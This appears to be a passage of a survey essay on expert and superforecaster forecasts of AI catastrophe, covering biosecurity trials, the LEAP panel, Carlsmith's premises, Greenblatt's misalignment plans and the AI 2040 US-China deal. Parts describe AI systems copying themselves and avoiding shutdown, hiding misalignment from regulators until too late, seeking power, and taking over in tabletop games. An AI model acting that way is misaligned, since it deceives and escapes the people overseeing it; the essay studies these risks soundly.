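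Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters saw the trial's results and again estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. Their median forecast for 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

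These changes are modest, given that the forecasters had overestimated the AI group's success rate by a factor of five. But the trial tested mid-2025 models, and the forecasts were for 2028. Much of the risk might also come from accidents or trained scientists, and a trial on novices provides no evidence about either.

Answers to a further question support that explanation. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median risk was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. The medians lie almost on a straight line, and extending it to a success rate of zero gives a risk of about 0.2%. The forecasters seem to have thought that roughly this much risk would remain even if AI were useless to novices. The estimate is rough, since it again treats medians as one person's beliefs, but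 it is close to the 0.3% risk that would remain with the AI safeguards in the earlier survey.

The forecasters did not expect the more dangerous results soon. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Experts had badly misjudged progress on the virology test, so these predictions could easily be too low.

The spread of answers is at least as informative as the medians. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts for 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The low end is equivalent to about one such outbreak every 20,000 years, and the high end to about one a century. In the second survey, the range for the hypothetical trials was much narrower. Parry and colleagues suggest that this was because the forecasters had seen the trial's results and each other's predictions. The results are a good reason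 to converge, but other people's predictions are a weaker one, because a group can agree more closely without getting closer to the truth.

### Disputes about the evidence

Experts can keep disagreeing this widely because there is so little evidence to check their estimates against. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* was able to start from records of real crimes. For biology, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that the rate of attempted sophisticated attacks is "effectively zero", so experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened. It recommends training experts in calibration and including specialists in weapons and defence as well as biosecurity.

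Waiting for outcomes would not help much either. The chance of 50 years without such an epidemic is 86% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and still 47% if it is 1.5%. Fifty years without one would therefore favour the lower figure by a likelihood ratio of less than 2.

Some critics think concern about AI goes beyond what the research supports. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviews early studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. In one, three small groups of students with no scientific training used the models to gather information, but the study did not randomly assign anyone to work without them. A study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, randomly assigned 45 participants to work with or without AI, and the groups with AI did not produce significantly better plans than those with only the internet. The review also stresses that an attacker needs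 more than knowledge. These criticisms of the early evidence are fair, but the models in those studies were much weaker than today's, and a small study can miss a real difference.

Lack of skill may not be what prevents biological attacks. Transformer noted that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet such attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told the outlet that this makes it hard to know whether knowledge is the real barrier. The rarity of attacks suggests that very few trained scientists want to cause an epidemic. It is less reassuring about AI, which might give the same ability to far more people, a few of whom do want to. However, most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated attackers than novices, and the laboratory trial did not test people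 with training.

A separate estimate shows how uncertain the numbers are even for a single route to disaster. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers only epidemics started deliberately by individuals or very small groups. Without more capable AI, the estimated risk was 0.15% a year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. With AI that could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and no new safeguards, the estimate rose to 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. The two ranges overlap a great deal, but most of the uncertainty comes from factors that affect both estimates, so the increase is less doubtful than the overlap suggests.

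Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed that work and gave medians of 0.1% without the AI and 0.6% with it. Their answers only weakly confirm the estimate, because the reviewers had already read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and figures, and the superforecasters had taken part in the 2025 survey. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which discusses using language models in place of human experts, notes that groups of human experts disagree, so even their estimates are an uncertain standard.

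The experts disagree more about the size of the risk than about what to do. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on extreme risks, told Transformer that the "vast majority" of things that would reduce biological risk have nothing to do with AI, and Batalis agreed. That fits the survey's medians, which imply that about three quarters of the risk left after AI safeguards and screening would exist even without the new AI ability. Better public health systems would help whether an epidemic began with a chatbot, a trained scientist or an accident.

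## Expert panels and tournaments on AI catastrophe

The biosecurity survey covered one kind of disaster in a single year. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has polled AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public on many possible effects of AI since summer 2025. In its ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years.

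They considered different scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. With slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's forecasts, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*:

| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
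|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress increases the risk roughly fivefold, which fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. The slow scenario limits AI's abilities only until 2030, so its 2% can include risk from more capable AI developed later. Someone who expected AI to overtake people in 2045, for example, would have to include the danger from that in their estimate.

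An overall forecast also needs a probability for each scenario. In 2025 the institute reported that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. If moderate progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress, the overall risk by 2100 is then at least 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or about 3.8%. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out that the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for events. An expert could therefore answer 23% for "rapid" while being almost certain that most of the panel would choose something else. The institute agreed to correct part of its wording, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The ambiguity has a limited effect on the overall risk, since any mix of the scenarios gives a risk between 2% and 10% by 2100.

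### Warnings and restrictions

The panel also forecast a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Assuming such an event happens, the experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. For the experts, that implies an overall chance of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Panellists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

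Some panellists thought events like these would reduce the risk of something worse. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill as much as 10% of humanity, and some expected warning events to trigger protective rules before that happened. On that view, the remaining risk is the chance that no warning comes in time or that the resulting rules do not work.

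In the panel's rapid scenario, AI matches the best humans by 2030, but the panel's forecasts imply only a 16% chance of a 50-death event by 2031. That chance would presumably be higher if progress were rapid, but the first clear warning could still easily come after the AI that people needed to be warned about.

None of the catastrophe forecasts in the institute's summary compares a world with strict regulation to one without it. The closest question was whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. These forecasts don't cover how much risk such a restriction would remove.

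Panellists who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to powers the European Union would gain in August 2026. Those who expected a later one thought voluntary restraint by companies would make government action unnecessary, or that governments would keep regulating the use of AI rather than its release. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released them. The institute planned to follow news about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and related models to see whether any government action on them would count.

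Another panel did estimate risk both with and without safeguards. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give their answers over several rounds. The study asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted to reduce them, and they still rated five as high with "pragmatic mitigations". A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm such as a global collapse of democracy.

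The Delphi study supports the general pattern that safeguards reduce risk but leave some behind. But counting the risks above a threshold is a poor way to measure how much safeguards help, since a fall from 11% to 9% changes the count by as much as a fall from 50% to 9%. The individual figures also look high next to LEAP's. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The forecasts of LEAP's experts implied about 16% over a similar period for an event that could be far less deadly. The risks in the Delphi study overlap, and its definition of catastrophe includes political harms that LEAP's question leaves out, but even allowing for this, the two panels probably disagree.

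### The 2022 tournament

The institute's earlier work put more effort into finding out why people disagree. From June to October 2022, it brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made private forecasts, then tried to persuade each other, with bonus payments for persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' forecasts accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises the results. By the end, the medians for 2100 were:

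| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The discussions changed few minds. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that the private forecasts of extinction from AI had started at 6% for AI experts and 0.5% for superforecasters (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The gap therefore halved in percentage points, but the experts' final figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger hesitated to attribute even this change to persuasion, because AI was in the news throughout.

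*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on long-term questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme long-term forecasts but not short-term ones. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats too, so some of the disagreement probably reflects differing views of how fragile the world is in general.

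The tournament's experts were not typical of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that community. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. This may help explain why the median expert in the tournament put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause at 20%, while the median LEAP expert in 2026 put it at 15% even assuming rapid AI progress.

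The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%.

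Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change. The institute also found no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the short-term results don't show that the experts were also right about extinction.

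The errors in forecasting AI progress give superforecasters whose low estimates relied on slow progress a reason to raise them. LEAP's experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2100 about five times as likely. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by five gives about 2%, still below the experts' 3%. This is only a rough guide, because the factor comes from a different panel and applies to a less severe event.

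### Sceptics and worriers

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 sceptics of AI risk, most of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would never recover.

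The sceptics' median estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar body would conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

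According to Karger, the sceptics thought there was about a 1% chance of this. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. For their beliefs to be consistent, the estimate has to fall very slightly if it does not happen:

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.091% ≈ 0.1%

The sceptics would therefore change their minds a great deal if the unlikely outcome occurred, but hardly at all otherwise. The institute calculated that learning the answer to this question would, on average, narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement would remain in 2030 even if everyone responded to the evidence as they had said they would.

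Despite their different headline estimates, the two groups agreed on a good deal. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human performance in almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. Much of the dispute was about how soon the harm might come. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones.

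They also disagreed about how well society would respond to danger. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them credited growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics still considered the issue important despite their low estimates, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Carlsmith's six premises

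A review of a single argument shows more precisely where superforecasters become less worried. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had multiplied the probabilities of six premises to estimate a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, funded the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the argument. Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

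| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI that plans and understands its situation well enough to seek power | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
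| The problem grows until nearly all humans have lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the technology. Their first four answers imply about a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, not far below Carlsmith's 13.5%. They differed most on the fifth premise, that the damage would keep growing until humans lost control, which they thought one-eighth as likely as Carlsmith did. They seem to have been confident that people would contain a disaster, much like the LEAP panellists who expected warnings to lead to protective rules. If so, their low overall estimate depends on safeguards that people would mostly have to introduce or strengthen after something had gone wrong.

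Carlsmith did not move far from the 5% estimate towards the superforecasters' lower numbers, because Carlsmith found their written arguments not very persuasive and their record on long-term questions is short. But Carlsmith accepted that their numbers were some evidence against the 5%, since higher ones would have been evidence for it. Carlsmith was less willing to defer to them on the sixth premise, which is largely a question of ethics. If Carlsmith's 95% for that premise replaced the superforecasters' figure, the product of their probabilities would be 0.5%.

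The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% is five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Each median can come from a different person, so the product does not have to equal the overall estimate. Forecasters may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate the later ones, which would make the product too low. Or they may find it hard to express a probability much smaller than 1%, which would make the overall estimate too high.

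### Percentages, odds and the lowest answer

The institute found evidence of that difficulty among the public. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. It also gave them ten examples of known probabilities, such as the chance of dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes a US president (1 in 10 million). The median for AI extinction fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

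This shows that the public's 2% meant little, but 1 in 30 million is not a better estimate. The institute changed the format and added very small examples at the same time, and either could have lowered the answers. A scale from 0% to 100% can pull answers up, and an example of 1 in 10 million can pull them down. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute removed the smallest examples in a follow-up, several people picked the lowest number still offered. They may have meant only "very unlikely".

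As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity on the tournament's announcement, expected a smaller effect on them because the experts already had views about AI risk and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a much smaller effect would matter. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of 1,000, it would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000.

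Several of the expert medians are well below 1% (0.38% in the tournament, 0.12% among the sceptics and 0.08% for 2030 in LEAP), so a hard floor of 1% cannot explain the expert figures. Subtler rounding is harder to rule out. Good Judgment's public platform accepts forecasts in steps of one percentage point, so forecasters there get little practice in distinguishing 0.01% from 0.001%. A comment on the institute's research plan, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, argues that people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the other way round. Using the median limits the effect of a few strange answers, but it does not correct the error if most people round in the same direction.

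Recording errors can also make a forecast look too low. Carlsmith found that Good Judgment's data listed one reviewer's answer as 0.01% on several questions. In the written review, that person had left one of these questions unanswered and had given answers like "less than .5%" for others. Carlsmith corrected the public version.

The institute has begun to test which question formats work better. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) asked 1,147 people about uncertain quantities. For some questions, people estimated the probability that a quantity would pass a certain value, and for others, the value that it had a given chance of passing. The second format produced more reliable answers. It could help with questions such as when AI will reach some ability, but an extinction question has no such quantity to estimate.

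Another experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, compares ways of asking about low-probability events. Karger said in 2024 that some formats seemed to give more accurate answers, but only a few hundred people had taken part and the result might not last. To illustrate the idea, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, but after learning the figure for lightning, changed the answer to about 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. Researchers can check a method on stings because someone has counted the deaths, but they cannot check it on AI catastrophes.

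### Forecasting without a reference class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these forecasts are useless for government policy because there are no similar past events to count. Forecasters usually start from a reference class, a set of such events, like the accidents in an insurer's records. Past events such as the extinction of an animal species or the Industrial Revolution give little idea of how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligent AI. Theory can sometimes make up for a missing reference class. Astronomers, for example, estimate the risk from giant asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. No comparable theory exists for AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider the forecasts guesses.

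The spread of answers supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In the tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on other questions cannot show which forecasters to trust, and the later finding that accuracy had no correlation with views on risk is consistent with this. However, they also wrote that anyone who did rely on the estimates should use the superforecasters', because forecasting specialists tend to do better than subject experts. The tournament's results since then do not support that preference for AI.

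Narayanan and Kapoor think the estimates are more likely to be too high than too low. People who find AI frightening may be more likely to study its risks, and ordinary scoring would barely penalize them for exaggerating rare ones. To show this, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. Under the logarithmic score, this floor worsens that forecaster's average score by only about 0.0001 points per forecast, while luck makes individual scores vary far more. Telling with confidence which forecaster was better would take around 100 million forecasts, or about a trillion under the Brier score.

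That result depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. A test that used only rare events could detect exaggerated forecasts much faster, by the same arithmetic that applies to a test with no failures. If a forecaster gives each of 299 unrelated events a 1% chance and none of them happens, the forecasts are probably too high, because accurate forecasts would have only a 5% chance of that outcome. Exaggeration of rare risks can therefore be measured in principle. However, someone who forecasts lightning and bee stings well may not forecast AI risk well, and the lack of a reference class for AI is still a problem.

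Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic score pushes uncertain forecasters towards the top of their range, because it severely penalises a forecast of zero for an event that then happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The best answer under the score is the average, 0.37%, not the middle value of 0.1%. But 0.37% is also the overall probability that the forecaster's beliefs imply, and the right one to use in a decision, so reporting it isn't an exaggeration.

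Forecasters reply that important decisions often concern unique events. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a war with North Korea, which governments must plan for without a set of similar wars to count. Karger argues that anyone who debates AI policy already assumes something about the size of the risk, and that stating it as a number lets others see and challenge the assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor make such an assumption themselves. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a 15% chance of AI doom as optimistic, they objected that this was about a thousand times too high to be called optimistic, which puts their own limit for optimism at around 0.015%.

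Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, had a similar argument with Nassim Taleb, a writer on extreme risks who, with colleagues, had called the research a "masquerade". In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock and colleagues asked how anyone could justify extreme precautions without at least an unspoken judgement of how likely disaster is. They left open how much training could improve such judgements. Taleb's side replied in *The Probability Conflation* (2023) that decision-makers are usually badly equipped to use probabilities, and asked for proof that better probabilities bring real benefits. Tetlock's question is hard to avoid and is a reason to use rough probabilities, but not to treat 3% and 0.38% as measurements.

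Narayanan and Kapoor favour government policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high. A second reader noted that companies make AI more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so forecasters have no clear picture of a world without safeguards for comparison. Some sceptics in the 2023 project cared less about the exact probability. One saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die than to a 25% chance.

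## Estimates tied to policy scenarios

Most of the panel forecasts gave one probability to cover every way that governments and companies might respond to AI. Some forecasters start from the responses instead. They list several levels of political and corporate effort, estimate the risk of catastrophe at each level, and weight each estimate by the chance that people will make that much effort:

total risk = sum of (probability of each level × risk at that level)

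The levels must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. The method separates how hard people will try to prevent a catastrophe from how much their efforts would help. It also gives a residual risk for each level.

### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described five possible responses to misaligned AI in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) and estimated the risk of an AI takeover under each. The responses differ in how much political will they need and how much time they allow for safety work.

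A commenter on the plans put them in a table, multiplied each plan's risk by that plan's probability, and added up the results. The risks are Greenblatt's, and the probabilities appear to be too.

| Plan | What it assumes | Probability | Takeover risk | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation allows ten years of slow, careful development | 5% | 7% | 0.35% |
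| B | The US government secures one to three years for safety work | 10% | 13% | 1.3% |
| C | The leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| D | A small team inside a company works on safety with limited computing power | 45% | 45% | 20.25% |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | 15% | 75% | 11.25% |
| Total | | 100% | | 38.15% |

Plan D is roughly today's situation, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. It accounts for more than half of the total. Compared with Plan D, Plan A removes about 84% of the risk (1 − 7/45).

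Suppose a political campaign moved 20 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A. Strong international cooperation would then be five times as likely as in the table, but the total would fall only to about 31%:

38.15% − 0.20 × (45% − 7%) = 30.55%

Even if Plan A were certain, the risk would still be 7%. Reducing it further would require making Plan A itself safer.

Greenblatt concluded that people should concentrate on Plans C and D, and stressed the role of company staff and leaders. The table helps to explain why. Lowering the risk under Plan D from 45% to 35% would cut the total by 4.5 points, whereas removing all the risk from Plan A would cut it by only 0.35 points. Moving 20 points of probability from Plan D to Plan C would lower the total to about 33%. This is nearly as low as it would be if they moved to Plan A, and it would require a policy change at one company instead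 of a treaty.

These calculations assume that the plans themselves cause the differences in risk, but some of the differences may have other causes. A world that agrees on a strong treaty may have unusually competent leaders, who would have handled AI better even without the treaty. AI may also have already done something frightening in that world, which would suggest that the technology is more dangerous than people had thought. Greenblatt's 7% is a conditional forecast, so it would include both effects. A campaign that pushed a reluctant government into signing the same treaty might reduce the risk by less than the table implies, or by more.

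The commenter also doubted the 13% risk estimate for Plan B, because the United States might not be able to spend one to three years on safety while China kept going. Greenblatt replied that the plan could include sabotaging Chinese AI companies. The commenter then used a language model to re-estimate the risk, which produced 27%, with a range of 15% to 45%. This is very weak evidence, and using 27% would raise the total by only 1.4 points because Plan B is unlikely. The same doubt matters more for Plan C, which also relies on a lead over competitors. If the risk under Plan C were 40% instead of 20%, the total would rise by 5 points.

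### A deal between the United States and China

Greenblatt and five co-authors also wrote *AI 2040*, a much more detailed version of the cooperative scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it.

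The two governments do not trust each other, so the agreement depends on each being able to check what the other is doing. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but is not listed as an author, explains how they could do this in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so inspectors could ensure that new chips went only to licensed buyers. Most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records would help trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. They would then move the chips to data centres that both sides could inspect and monitor. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

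Both countries would then raise the permitted level of AI ability together, and stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Companies would keep these systems in guarded data centres, have other companies' AI systems monitor them, and use them to research alignment. Kokotajlo described a further precaution in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the data centres the other had built since signing it, either with remote kill switches or by seizing data centres that its rival had agreed to build abroad. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada.

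The authors think this plan, or something like it, will probably not happen. Kokotajlo said they put the chance at between 5% and 20%, while Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* gives their range as 3% to 15%.

Friedman thinks the authors have misjudged the politics. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. Being able to verify compliance through inspections doesn't make an agreement worth keeping. This is a strong argument that a deal is unlikely, but it has less bearing on how dangerous AI would be if the two countries reached one.

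Greenblatt accepts that the plan is unlikely but thinks weaker versions would also help. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi's blog post collecting responses to the scenario, quotes Greenblatt as saying that verification and very strong transparency would be enough "to go pretty far". If so, a partial agreement might belong somewhere between Plans A and B in the table. Kokotajlo has changed one part of the strategy since publication and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same.

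### Why about 15% would remain

Kokotajlo put the chance of "total catastrophe" at something like 15% even if governments carried out the plan, and added that "different people have different answers". This is about twice Greenblatt's 7%, but the figures may not measure the same thing. Greenblatt's covers only AI takeover. Kokotajlo did not define "total catastrophe", and he also worries about a world war and about a few people using AI to seize permanent power.

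Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous AI system because they believe it is safe. A system that knew it was misaligned might hide this until it no longer needed to, so developers might not discover the problem until it was too late to fix, even if they had tested the system. Kokotajlo expects the danger to be greatest early in the agreement, before regulators have gained experience and scientists have had much time to study the systems.

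The second most likely failure is a breakdown of the deal. A war over Taiwan could end the inspections, for example, even if it had nothing to do with AI. Each country would then fear that the other was racing in secret and would probably start racing too. They would also have more chips than before the deal, so a final stage of development that would have taken a year in 2029 might take a month in 2033. The arrangements for destroying new data centres are meant to prevent such a race. Friedman objects that the arrangements could make a crisis worse, because a country that expected to lose its data centres would have a reason to strike first.

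Arms agreements give some idea of how long such a deal might last. Alexander notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and that treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted about two years. According to Friedman, the plan gives its own agreement a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years.

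That figure is hard to reconcile with the 15%. Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions. If every breakdown led back to a race with a 50% chance of catastrophe, breakdowns alone would contribute 24% (0.48 × 50%). To keep the total at 15%, the average risk after a breakdown could be at most about 31% (15/48), even if there were no risk while the deal was working.

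Several explanations are possible. An "impaired" agreement might still be fairly safe, and Kokotajlo expects that even if a deal collapsed, researchers would understand AI better than if there had never been one. The estimates may also come from different people. Or the 15% could be too low. Kokotajlo offered that figure loosely in conversation, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Undeclared chips are a smaller concern. A country might secretly train a dangerous AI system on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors failed to find. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project of this size would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo points out that anyone who expects it to take only two years should be even more worried about the present, because companies with far more chips could gain that advantage in a few months. This is a good argument for having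 some kind of agreement, but it doesn't make the hidden project less dangerous. The plan would also require companies to publish their research methods, which a secret project could copy. And as algorithms improve, developers will need fewer chips to train a dangerous system, so inspectors would eventually have to find much smaller clusters of chips.

The other main source of risk is that nobody may find a reliable way to align superintelligence. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers would probably need more than a decade working alone, but might need only a few years with help from a huge number of trustworthy, expert-level AI systems. If the researchers had not succeeded by 2040, the two countries could extend the pause.

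An extension would give the deal more time to collapse. If the 48% chance over ten years reflects a constant annual risk, the chance of a breakdown within 20 years is 1 − 0.52², or about 73%. The countries would therefore have to weigh the danger of going ahead too soon against the higher chance of a breakdown if they wait longer.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting development, doubts that the research would succeed. Soares expects people working with AI systems to settle on wrong answers and then ignore the warnings. But thezvi also quotes Soares calling the scenario the "best concrete vision of a positive future" yet written. Kokotajlo says people at MIRI expect the plan to fail even earlier, when officials approve expert-level systems that only seem to be aligned.

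The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In about ten, the United States and China had agreed in principle to something like the plan before the game began. These games went much better on average, but some still ended badly. In roughly two, governments limited the number of chips used for AI development without checking what companies did with them. Researchers made little progress on alignment, a new US administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI systems took over. In another game, researchers solved alignment but the US president became a dictator.

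The exercises can reveal problems that a plan's designers missed, but can't measure how risky the plan is. The person playing the AI systems decides whether they are aligned, so the number of games that end in a takeover depends partly on what the players already believe.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

A recent decision by Anthropic shows how far a single company's action falls short of these plans. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has put off pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of training, until at least January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explaining that the delay of at least six weeks is meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers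 needed to run a copy. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay announcing the delay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough" in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The delay could postpone dangerous AI abilities by much less than six weeks, because other companies keep training their models and a company that postpones one large training run can continue other research.

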